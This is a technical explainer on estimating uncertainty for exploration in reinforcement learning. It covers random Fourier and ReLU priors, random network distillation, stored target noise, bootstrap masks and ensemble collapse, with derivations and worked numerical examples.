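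Most agents with priors have used small random networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), the same kind of network as the trainable part. The engineer chooses a distribution for the weights, but it is hard to predict what distribution of functions this will produce. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, note that independent normal distributions on the weights constrain the function only weakly, so a model can generalise in unexpected ways outside its training data. They add noise to the training inputs and train the model to be uncertain at these noisy inputs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues keep the additive prior but specify the properties of the function directly. They decide how closely its values at two inputs should be related, then build random functions with that property.

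### A regression with gaps in the data

To compare priors, Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew a random smooth curve over inputs from 0 to 10 and sampled 150 noisy training points from it in three tight clusters with wide gaps between them. They trained three ensembles of ten members each. In the plain ensemble, each member had its own starting weights and its own random reweighting of the data. The other two ensembles added a frozen prior to each member. One used random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the other used sums of random cosine waves, which they call randomized Fourier networks.

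Between the clusters, the plain ensemble and the ensemble with ReLU priors both had low uncertainty, although their predictions were inaccurate. With Fourier priors, uncertainty grew with distance from the clusters.

The random ReLU networks were almost straight lines over the whole range. Each unit adds one bend, and with random weights the bends tend to be slight or to fall outside the data. If all the bias terms (the constants added inside each unit) are zero, doubling the input doubles the output, so a network with one input variable computes an exactly straight line over positive values. When the prior is nearly straight, a trainable network that matches the prior's negative at three clusters will also come close to matching it in the gaps.

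The test favours the Fourier priors because the target curve came from the same family of random functions. It also changes the trainable network along with the prior, since the two had the same architecture. Diaz-Bone and colleagues next ran a fairer test on eight real regression datasets. They sorted each dataset along one input and held out the middle third as unfamiliar points. The table gives the detection score, which is the probability that an ensemble's uncertainty is higher at a badly predicted unfamiliar point than at a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. It also gives the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error.

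| Ensemble | Detection, real data | Correlation, real data | Detection, random curve | Correlation, random curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, reweighted data | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Fourier prior, length-scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Fourier prior, length-scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

The ReLU prior scores 0.995 on the random curve even though its uncertainty collapsed in the gaps. The detection score depends only on how points rank by disagreement, so an ensemble with a disagreement of 0.01 at the clusters and 0.02 between them would get a perfect score. An agent that adds disagreement to its reward also needs the disagreement to be the right size.

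On the real data, the Fourier priors were clearly better at finding gaps, but the plain ensemble's uncertainty followed the size of the errors best. One likely reason is that Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained the networks with priors only to cancel the prior at the training inputs, while a separate network learned the mean from the labels. The uncertainty from the networks with priors therefore depends on where the data lie and not on how hard the target is to fit. The plain ensemble trained on the labels, so its members can disagree more where the target is hard to fit.

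### Random Fourier priors

The Fourier prior of one ensemble member is a sum of $m$ cosine waves:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

Each member draws its own frequencies $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\ell$ in every direction, and its own shifts $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. The frequencies and shifts then stay fixed. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used 1,024 waves.

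The number $\ell$ is the length-scale, the distance over which the function's values stay related. Averaging the product $g(x)g(x')$ over random draws removes the shifts and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,g(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\omega^\top(x-x')\big)\big] = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

Setting $x = x'$ shows that the prior has a standard deviation of 1 at every input, so the prior scale $\beta$ sets the disagreement far from the data. The correlation between the prior's values at two inputs is 0.61 when the inputs are a distance $\ell$ apart, 0.14 at $2\ell$ and 0.01 at $3\ell$.

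With more waves, $g$ comes closer to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian process on data then shows how uncertainty should return. After a single exact observation at distance $d$, the remaining standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)}$$

If the robot has visited one cell and its inputs are row and column numbers, the formula gives these values for $\beta = 1$:

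| Distance from the visited cell | $\ell = 0.5$ | $\ell = 2$ | $\ell = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 2 cells | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 cells | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 8 cells | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At $\ell = 0.5$, uncertainty is almost as high next to the visited cell as in the far corner, so the robot would have to enter every cell to remove it. At $\ell = 8$, one visit removes nearly all the uncertainty about the surrounding cells, and a few more visits spread across the floor would leave little in the gaps between them. A very long length-scale therefore has the same fault as the ReLU prior.

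A very short length-scale also makes training harder, because the trainable network has to cancel every rise and fall of the prior at the visited inputs, and any it fails to cancel leaves disagreement about familiar states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues give this as the reason the best length-scale differed between their exploration tasks. Among the values 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, a length-scale of 1 led to the best exploration for a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, and 7.5 was best for a simulated running cheetah, whose state is 17 numbers.

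Part of the difference comes from the distances between states. If the state's 17 numbers were independent with variance 1, two random states would be about 5.8 apart. With $\ell = 1$, their prior values would have a correlation of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so almost every state would look entirely new. With $\ell = 7.5$, the correlation would be 0.74. But the number of dimensions doesn't fully determine the best length-scale, which was 1 for a robot arm with a 27-number state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length-scale for each task by trying all four values and comparing how well the agent explored, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a real robot.

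The number of waves also matters. A common shortcut replaces a Gaussian process with a regression on $m$ fixed waves, which takes much less computation. But the regression has only $m$ adjustable weights, and once the data have fixed them, no uncertainty remains anywhere. This problem, called variance starvation, makes the model overconfident far from its data.

### How the agent encodes its state

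The length-scale is meaningful only if the distance between two inputs reflects how similar the states are. On the robot's floor, distances computed from row and column numbers mostly reflect similarity. They fail to at walls, where the robot may need twenty steps to travel between two cells that are adjacent on the map.

A one-hot encoding represents the robot's cell as a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 for the current cell and 0 everywhere else. Any two different cells are then exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the encoding doesn't show which cells are near each other, and a prior can give every cell its own random value. Changing the length-scale changes the size of the disagreement but not which cells have it. In DeepSea, the falling-grid task that Osband and colleagues used in 2018, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that exploration hardly changed across the four length-scales. They conclude that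 almost any random prior gives a useful signal under one-hot encoding. The success of ReLU priors on that grid is therefore weak evidence that they suit problems with continuous states.

With one-hot encoding, visiting one cell does not lower the uncertainty of any other cell in particular, so the agent must visit each one. That is practical for 100 cells but not for camera images. Distances between images are a poor measure of similarity, because switching on a light changes every pixel while moving a key across the room changes only a few. Distances between features learned by another network can be a better measure, but those features change during training. A frozen prior that takes them as input therefore changes as a function of the state, and the trainable part has to cancel it again after each change. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested only agents that observe the state directly and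 leave learned features and images to future work.

Input scale matters more for a frozen network than for a trained one, which can adjust its weights. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that without normalisation a random network's output can vary so little that it carries almost no information about the input. They subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They initialise the mean and standard deviation by running a randomly acting agent before training starts.

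### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues introduced a method that uses a frozen random function without any reward predictor. A target network with random, frozen weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce that list on the observations the agent has collected. The signal is the squared error between the two networks' outputs, which should be small for familiar observations and large for new ones.

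In a first test, the predictor trained on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new pictures of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it. A predictor identical to the target network would have no error on any input, and so would give no signal, but ordinary gradient descent did not find such a predictor.

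Burda and colleagues designed their method to exclude two causes of prediction error. The first is randomness in the target. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the static never becomes predictable. Their method instead predicts the output of a frozen network, which is a fixed function of the observation, so randomness in the task's reward or next observation cannot make the target unpredictable. The second is a predictor that cannot represent the target, which they avoid by giving the predictor a rich enough architecture. The remaining error comes from lack of data, which the method is meant to measure, and from imperfect training.

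On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received only this signal consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the game reward added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

When all rewards are zero, an ensemble member with a prior network also outputs the copying error. Burda and colleagues observe that each number in the target network's output therefore acts like one member of such an ensemble, with all members sharing their hidden layers.

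Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this observation for infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. If the target and predictor have $K$ outputs each, half the average squared error has exactly the same distribution as the variance of a plain ensemble of $K+1$ separately trained networks. The ensemble needs one extra member because it has to estimate the mean from its own members. In a test with ten training points, the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks became wider.

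The result holds only if the hidden layers hardly change during training, because otherwise the outputs that share them are not independent of one another. Real networks learn features, so their hidden layers do change, and Zanger and colleagues leave the relationship at finite width open. They also show that with a different target, each error is an exact posterior sample except for its mean. This target adds the variance from earlier layers, which Bobby He and colleagues had already added to ensembles.

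### Copying errors as an upper bound

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) justifies using copying errors as uncertainty estimates without comparing them to an ensemble. It proves that the estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate.

The reason for the lower limit is short. Let $f$ be a random function from the prior, $X$ the visited inputs and $x$ a new input. The copy $h$ learns only the values $f(X)$. Of all possible predictions from those values, the conditional mean has the smallest average squared error, and that error is the posterior variance. Any other copy does worse on average:

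$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h(x))^2\big] \;\ge\; \operatorname{Var}\big[f(x)\mid f(X)\big]$$

For a normally distributed prior, the variance on the right depends only on which inputs the agent has visited, not on the function's values at those inputs. The same variance therefore applies to an unknown reward function, if that function is a plausible draw from the same prior and the agent observes its values exactly.

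If a new cell is one length-scale away from the only visited cell, the correlation between their values is 0.61. The best copy predicts 0.61 times the value at the visited cell, and its average squared error is 0.63, which is the posterior variance. A copy that repeats the value from the visited cell has an error of 0.79, and one that predicts zero has an error of 1. Poor generalisation by the copying network can only inflate the estimate above the posterior variance.

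The inequality holds for an average over many random functions, so a handful of them can fall short by chance. A more serious limit is that the estimate is conservative only relative to the chosen prior. The guarantee holds even if the network copies the random functions badly, but it doesn't protect against choosing the wrong kind of random function. If the functions are nearly straight lines, the posterior variance in a gap between clusters is tiny, and an estimate can exceed it while being far too small for the real reward.

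### Copying error or disagreement about reward

Random network distillation takes less computation than an ensemble, because it needs one trained network and one frozen one, while an ensemble of $K$ reward predictors with priors needs $K$ of each. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) describes ensembles as often computationally demanding and hard to implement, so it uses distillation for an agent that plans with a learned model. The model learns to predict the copying error instead of the task reward, so the agent can plan towards states it expects to find unfamiliar. More recently, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses the error to choose which of many copies of a game to continue from when several have the same score.

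The copying error is harder to interpret than disagreement between reward predictors, which is in units of reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the copying error as an unnormalised distance that shrinks with repeated visits at a rate depending on the details of training. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the random network also needs a suitable initialisation, and the error fades as the predictor generalises to states it has not seen.

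In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) object to the usual practice of adding the signal to the reward. The agent then learns that a state is interesting only after visiting it, so the signal can't draw it there for the first time. They also argue that the error on a plain random function shrinks too quickly to guide long-term exploration, because it ignores where an action leads. The disagreement between reward predictors also ignores this, so the objection applies equally to it.

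The main difference is that the copying error does not depend on the task reward. This hardly matters for infinitely wide networks, where an ensemble's variance depends on the training inputs and not on the targets. In networks of ordinary size, a reward predictor can learn which inputs affect the reward. If the colour of the floor tiles never does, the ensemble's members may learn to ignore it and agree about a room with tiles of a new colour, while the copying error there would still be high. Ignoring the reward helps when the agent has no task yet, but is wasteful when most new inputs are irrelevant to the task.

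The copying error also cannot reflect noise in the reward. After one visit to the charging dock and enough replay, the error there is close to zero, even if a loose connector makes the dock give a reward only half the time.

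## Why noise is added to the targets when data are replayed

Even with prior networks, an ensemble's members can agree too soon about a dock the robot has visited once. If they all replay the same stored reward, they all end up predicting it, at a speed that depends on the training.

If each replay closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a member's prediction and the reward, 32 replays leave $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, of the original disagreement, and 64 replays leave about 0.1%, even though the robot has visited the dock only once. In this failure, called ensemble collapse, the disagreement depends on how long the algorithm has trained rather than on how much evidence the robot has. It soon falls far below the real uncertainty about the dock, which may have a loose connector.

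The usual remedy is to train each member on a slightly different reward, made by adding a separate random number to the stored reward. This sum is the member's noisy target. Lemma 3 already included such noise. The noise's effect is easiest to see for a single state, where every quantity has a formula.

### One state seen $n$ times

Suppose the robot has taken the same action in the same state $n$ times and received rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Each reward is an unknown average $\theta$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data, the belief about $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\lambda$. Member $k$ draws a value $\tilde\theta_k$ from that belief and a noise number $z_i^k$ of variance $\sigma^2$ for each reward, and then minimises

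$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i + z_i^k - \theta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\big(\theta - \tilde\theta_k\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the member's prediction:

$$\theta_k = \frac{\sum_i (r_i + z_i^k) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\tilde\theta_k}{n + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}}$$

The rewards are the same for every member, so only the noise and the prior draws make the predictions differ. In the numerator, the $n$ noise numbers contribute a variance of $n\sigma^2$ and the prior draw contributes $(\sigma^2/\lambda)^2\lambda = \sigma^4/\lambda$. The variance across members is therefore

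$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + \sigma^4/\lambda}{(n+\sigma^2/\lambda)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n + \sigma^2/\lambda}$$

This is exactly the posterior variance from Bayes' rule. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the same expression for the variance of the random part of each entry in a table of value estimates, with $v$ denoting the noise variance.

Without the noise, the first term in the numerator disappears and the variance across members is

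$$\frac{\sigma^4/\lambda}{(n+\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}$$

which equals the square of the correct variance divided by $\lambda$. If the data should leave a tenth of the original standard deviation, the noiseless ensemble has a hundredth of it. The table gives the standard deviation across members for $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$.

| Visits $n$ | With noisy targets (exact posterior) | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
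| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 999 | 0.032 | 0.0010 |

Disagreement falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with noise, like the uncertainty about the coin, but as $1/n$ without it. After 99 visits, the ensemble trained without noise has a disagreement of 0.01, which would be correct only after 9,999 visits.

A larger prior scale can make up for the missing noise at one visit count, but not at several at once. Raising the standard deviation of the prior draws from 1 to 10 brings the noiseless ensemble's standard deviation back to 0.10 at 99 visits, but also raises it to 1.0 at nine visits, where it should be 0.32, and to 10 in an unvisited state.

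Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. They consider ensembles with priors and no noise, allow any prior scale, penalty and weighting of the data that keeps the average prediction correct, and calculate the smallest possible error. Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If every cell of the robot's floor has its own weight and $\sigma^2=\lambda=1$, their bound becomes

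$$\frac12\sum_{i}\ln\frac{1+\bar n}{1+n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the expected number of visits to cell $i$ and $\bar n$ is the average over cells. The bound is zero when the robot visits all cells equally often. For two cells with 99 and 9 expected visits it is 0.55, about the error of a belief about one quantity whose standard deviation is 1.8 times too small.

An exploring robot visits cells unevenly because it passes its starting point in every episode but may reach the far corner only once in thousands of episodes. Noise should therefore matter more for exploration than for standard supervised learning, which may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Dwaracherla and colleagues note that Nixon and colleagues, who questioned the value of resampling the data in 2020, used small ensembles on problems with little noise and scored predictions only one at a time. Dwaracherla's group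 agrees that perturbing the data adds nothing significant when the signal-to-noise ratio is uniform and the priors are well tuned.

### Members with no pull towards their priors

The formulas above include a penalty that pulls each member towards its prior draw. Algorithm 1 has no such penalty, so whatever its prior, a sufficiently flexible network trained to convergence fits the average of its targets at a visited state. Without noise, every member predicts the average reward, so the variance across members is zero from the first visit onwards. Adding noise makes each member predict the average reward plus the average of its own $n$ noise values, which gives a variance of $\sigma^2/n$.

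Here are invented values for a dock that gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1 on four visits, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Member | Noise on first visit | Prediction after one visit | Average noise, four visits | Prediction after four visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.60 |

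The disagreement is 0.47 after one visit and 0.20 after four. The formula gives 0.50 and 0.25, and a sample of five members usually differs a little from these values. Without noise, all five members would predict 1 after the first visit and 0.75 after the fourth.

The spread in predictions must come from the prior where there are no data, such as in a room the robot has never entered, since there are no targets there to add noise to. Where the network has learned from data to cancel the prior, the spread comes from the noise.

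For a state with at least a few visits, $\sigma^2/n$ is close to the exact posterior variance. After one visit to the dock, with $\lambda = 1$, the two standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.45. The difference matters when the noise is larger than the prior scale. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the members disagree by 0.2 about a cell the robot has never entered and by 0.5 about a cell it has entered once. The disagreement about the second cell takes seven visits to fall below 0.2, so an agent that seeks disagreement would keep going back to the cell it knows better. Exact Bayesian uncertainty falls with every visit in this model, so it would not cause this behavior. Without a penalty, the prior scale should therefore be at least as large as $\sigma$.

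### Stored noise and fresh noise

The formulas also assume that each noise number belongs permanently to one member and one transition. It is easier to program fresh noise, which the algorithm draws anew whenever it builds a training batch, but fresh noise defeats the purpose. The average loss over random draws of $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\theta - r - z)^2\big] = (\theta - r)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Drawing fresh noise at each replay adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. This term does not depend on the prediction $\theta$, so the best fit for every ensemble member is the noiseless reward $r$. If a network averages the targets it has seen and $\sigma = 0.5$, then after 32 replays of a single visit its error has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.09$, the same as after 32 separate visits. Storing the noise with the visit would keep the standard deviation at 0.5.

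Some spread survives because gradient descent takes steps of a fixed size and each step follows the latest noise. Suppose every update moves the prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its target. The variance $V$ of the prediction settles where $V = (1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.11 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.035 for $\alpha = 0.01$. It does not depend on the number of visits. Like the spread from dropout, this jitter depends on a training setting, and it also changes from one update to the next.

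Training each member on separate random batches has the same limitation. Over a long run, each member trains on every stored transition about equally often, so the differences between their batches average out, as noise redrawn at each update does.

Redrawing the noise is harmless if the algorithm also restarts the fit. In the basic algorithm of the 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues redraw the noise on the whole dataset before each episode and then fit a new value function, which is in effect a new sample of what the values might be. Each fit proceeds in rounds, estimating the value over one step, then two, and so on, and they require the same noise in every round.

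In an example with four states and two actions, the agent has taken one action in state 4 only once and has practically unlimited data on everything else. If the values are stored in a table and not regularised towards a prior, the noise averages out everywhere except at that action, where it adds its full variance $v$. Later rounds of fitting carry this noise back to the states from which the agent can reach state 4. If each round used new noise, some rounds would overestimate the uncertain action and others would underestimate it. These errors would partly cancel on the way back, and a distant state would seldom look promising enough to the agent for it to set out for state 4. A deep ensemble trains continuously, without separate rounds of fitting, so the noise on each transition has to stay fixed for as long as that transition remains in the buffer.

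*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Randomized Reward* (Wang and Li, 2023) also fixes the noise before planning begins, but adds it to the planner's known reward function, not to training targets. The noise is drawn from a distribution that is narrow where the agent has many data and wide where it has few. If each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, the noise variance is proportional to $1/(n + c)$ for a constant $c$, which has the same form as the posterior variance. A formula gives the right amount of noise directly, so the method needs no ensemble to find it. But the formula requires fixed, known features, and a neural network learns its features from the data.

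### The perturbed buffer

Algorithm 6 in the 2017 paper is a short procedure for storing the noise. It keeps $K$ replay buffers, one per member. When a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ arrives, the algorithm does the following for each member $k$:

1. Draw a noise number $z^k$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$.
2. Append $(s, a, r+z^k, s')$ to buffer $k$.

During training, each member draws batches from its own buffer. Osband and colleagues use the procedure for value functions, with a penalty that pulls each member's weights towards its own prior draw. For a reward predictor with an additive prior, the next state is unnecessary and the loss for member $k$ is

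$$L_k(\theta_k) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(f_{\theta_k}(s_i,a_i) + \beta\,p_k(s_i,a_i) - r_i - z_i^k\big)^2$$

The buffers differ only in their rewards, and the paper recommends sharing the rest of the memory. For the simulated cheetah, a state has 17 numbers and an action has six, so a transition (state, action, reward and next state) takes 41. Ten full copies would take 410 numbers, while one copy with ten noise values takes 51.

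The noise doesn't have to be stored in memory. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the algorithm can give each transition a serial number $i$ and compute $z_i^k$ using the pair $(i, k)$ as the seed. Every replay then uses the same noise, and the only extra storage is one integer per transition. Generating noise of variance 1 and multiplying it by $\sigma$ during training also lets an engineer change $\sigma$ without rewriting the buffer.

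The seed has to be specific to the transition, not the state. If the algorithm computed the noise from the robot's cell, each member would add the same noise at every visit to the dock. The noise would never average out, and the members would still disagree by $\sigma$ after a thousand visits. The serial number should also be a running count, because a first-in-first-out queue reuses its storage slots, and a seed based on the slot would give a new transition the noise of the one it replaced.

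When the buffer discards a transition, it also discards the transition's noise, so the $n$ in the formulas is the number of visits still in the buffer. If the robot explored a room 50 times early on and has not returned, the buffer eventually holds no transitions from that room. After that, the members' predictions for the room drift as the networks train on other data.

### Bootstrap masks

Leaving out different transitions for each member also makes their data differ. Algorithm 7 in the 2017 paper leaves each transition out of each member's data with a 50% chance, as the 2018 agents do. The mask that records these choices needs only one bit per member for each transition. Like the noise, it must be permanent, because a mask that changed at every replay would only halve the number of times each member trains on each transition.

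Under a mask, each member learns the average of a random half of the rewards. If the $n$ observed rewards have variance $s^2$, the variance of this average across members is roughly $s^2/n$, the same as for stored noise but with the observed variance in place of $\sigma^2$. Masks therefore don't require choosing a noise level, and the level can differ between states. Osband and colleagues give both as advantages in their 2017 paper, and they chose masks over normally distributed noise for their 2018 agents because the variance could depend on the state. Suppose the robot has visited an empty cell and the dock with the loose connector 100 times each. Masks give a disagreement of about 0.05 at the dock and zero at the empty cell, while stored noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives 0.05 at both.

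Masks have the same weakness as resampling, because $s^2$ is zero when all the rewards so far have been equal. Some spread remains for a while because a member whose mask excludes every visit keeps its prior value, but the share of such members halves with each visit. Suppose the reward has been 1 on each of the first ten visits to the dock. Only one member in 1,024 would have a mask that excludes all ten, so five members would almost certainly all predict 1, whereas the coin calculation still gives a standard deviation of 0.08 after ten heads in a row.

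If rewards are deterministic, ensemble members should agree after one visit, so this weakness does no harm. Rewards in the DeepSea grid are deterministic, so the success of masks and priors there is little evidence about how masks handle noisy rewards. Some ensembles don't use masks. For example, *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) follows the original setup of bootstrapped DQN on Atari games, in which every member trains on all the data.

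### Noise that the network memorises

The noise averages out over $n$ visits only if the model averages the targets from those visits. A table does this automatically, because all visits to a cell share one entry. If the robot reports its position to the millimetre, however, it almost never records the same state twice. A flexible network that trains for long enough can then fit each noisy target separately instead of averaging the targets of nearby states.

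Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 positions within one square metre of floor, all with the same average reward, and the noise added to the targets has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. Ensemble members that average over the whole region disagree by $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. Members that have memorised their targets disagree by 0.5 at every recorded position, as if the robot had been to each only once. With members that memorise, a robot that seeks disagreement would stay in the region it knows best, and a cautious robot would avoid it.

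Extra replays make networks more likely to memorise the noise, because memorising takes more training than fitting the average. Penalising the trainable weights, using a smaller network or stopping training earlier all help, but they also make it harder for the network to cancel its prior. Reducing the noise scale $\sigma$ avoids that side effect, because even if a network memorises everything, the noise adds at most $\sigma$ of disagreement at a recorded state.

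Leftover noise matters less if the agent can't return to what it already knows. In *Neural Design for Genetic Perturbation Experiments*, Pacchiano, Wulsin and colleagues (2022) search for the gene whose removal from a cell has the largest desired effect. One of their ensembles trains each member on its own copy of the results, with noise of variance 1 added to every measurement. They treat the measurements as practically noiseless, so the matching value of $\sigma$ would be zero. But the algorithm chooses only among untested genes, scoring each by the highest prediction of any member, so the noise can help or harm only by changing those predictions. Their ensemble method was competitive with choosing genes at random in seven of eight tests, which is weak evidence about whether the noise helps or harms. A robot can always return to a familiar place, so leftover noise there can still affect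 its choices.

### Choosing the noise level

In linear regression, the added noise should have the same variance as the reward noise at each input. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that a large ensemble then matches the posterior exactly, provided that the loss weights each transition by the inverse of that variance and the prior draws match the prior belief. In a simulator, an engineer can estimate $\sigma$ by repeating the same action in the same state and taking the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, which occurs when the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

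Adding noise with the wrong $\sigma$ does less harm than adding no noise. At well-visited states the disagreement is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling $\sigma$ doubles the disagreement but doesn't change how fast it falls with $n$. Multiplying the signal by a constant can correct this error, but not the error from leaving out the noise, which makes the disagreement fall as $1/n$.

The value of $\sigma$ relative to the prior scale $\beta$ also matters. With a penalty that pulls towards the prior, and if the prior network's output has variance 1, the prior has the same weight as $\sigma^2/\beta^2$ visits. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, that is a quarter of a visit, so the first real reward largely determines the prediction. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 25 visits, so disagreement barely changes during the first few visits.

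When rewards are deterministic, the matching $\sigma$ is zero, but an engineer who isn't sure that they are may prefer a small positive value. This requires extra visits. With $\sigma = 0.1$, bringing the disagreement at a state down to 0.01 takes 100 visits, when one would have been enough. Using a single $\sigma$ also adds visits when only some states are noisy. A value of 0.5 suits the dock with the loose connector, but the robot then has to visit every empty cell 100 times to reach a disagreement of 0.05. Masks adapt to each state automatically, and the weighted loss does so if someone knows the noise at each state.

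Theoretical guarantees sometimes require far more noise than the environment contains. In the 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues prove a guarantee on how quickly a value-based agent learns in episodes of $H$ steps with rewards of 0 or 1. They set the noise variance to $3H^2$. The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$, one twelfth of the noise variance. They describe normally distributed noise as a coarse model of the errors in value targets. The proof requires the agent's estimates to be too high on average, which is a different goal from measuring uncertainty accurately.

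### Evidence of collapse in value ensembles

Knyazhitskiy (2025), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Bootstrapped DQNs*, directly measured collapse in ensembles of value functions on DeepSea. The program picked 64 random states at the start of each run, then repeatedly computed the standard deviation of the members' value estimates at those states during training and averaged the results. The comparison covered grids of 8 to 12 rows and ensembles of three to six members, settings in which about half the runs found the reward.

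Without priors, disagreement dropped early, and in runs that never found the reward it was about ten times lower than in unsuccessful runs with priors. With priors, it stayed high for much of training, and in successful runs it fell only around the time the agent had probably found the best policy. Priors also made the largest solvable grid about 1.5 times bigger.

These results would be expected if a lack of priors causes collapse, but low disagreement and failure could also share another cause, and the measurement covers only one small task. It also mainly tests the role of the priors, since target noise would have little effect in a grid where rewards are deterministic and the agent has not reached many of the 64 states. Knyazhitskiy could not reproduce the results of a 2023 method by Meng and colleagues that replaced the priors with noise.

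Keeping the members different can make them perform worse individually. Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten value networks on 55 Atari games, with one member choosing the actions in each episode. In most games, individual members played worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. To find out why, they trained two agents on identical batches from a shared buffer, with one agent playing 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that played less did much worse. Each member of a ten-member ensemble is in a similar position, because it generates only a tenth of its training data, and the rest comes from other members, whose actions rarely reveal where its estimates are wrong.

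Reward predictors largely avoid this problem because they do not choose actions. One policy collects all the data, and the ensemble members differ only in how they fit the same rewards. They also have no value targets that depend on actions the policy never took.

### Forcing the members apart

Other researchers add a term to the loss that directly rewards differences between members. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020), for example, applies this idea to the members' internal representations. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, apply it to the predictions of reward models. Their system trains five networks on a person's choices between pairs of short drone flights. It treats the reward at each moment as a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from the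 five predictions. The probability that flight 1 beats flight 2 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a flight's total reward and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This loss itself encourages collapse. If the mean rewards differ by 0.5 in the right direction and the denominator is 0.5, the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.84. If the members move closer together and the denominator falls to 0.1, the probability is practically 1 and the loss is lower. Once the networks rank most pairs correctly, training can therefore lower the loss just by making them agree. Merk and colleagues counter this with a target-spread loss:

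$$\big(\bar\sigma - 0.05\big)^2$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation across all time steps in the preference data. If the members' predictions become too similar, this term pushes them apart.

The target-spread loss prevents collapse, but it also fixes the average disagreement on the training data at about 0.05, whether the person has made 100 comparisons or 1,000. Disagreement can still vary within a flight, so the drone can use it to identify which parts are less certain, but the average no longer indicates whether the ensemble as a whole has learned more. The loss also doesn't directly control disagreement about flights outside the preference data. Stored noise produces a spread on the labelled data that shrinks at a known rate as comparisons are added, but it needs a numerical target to perturb, and a preference is only a choice between two flights.

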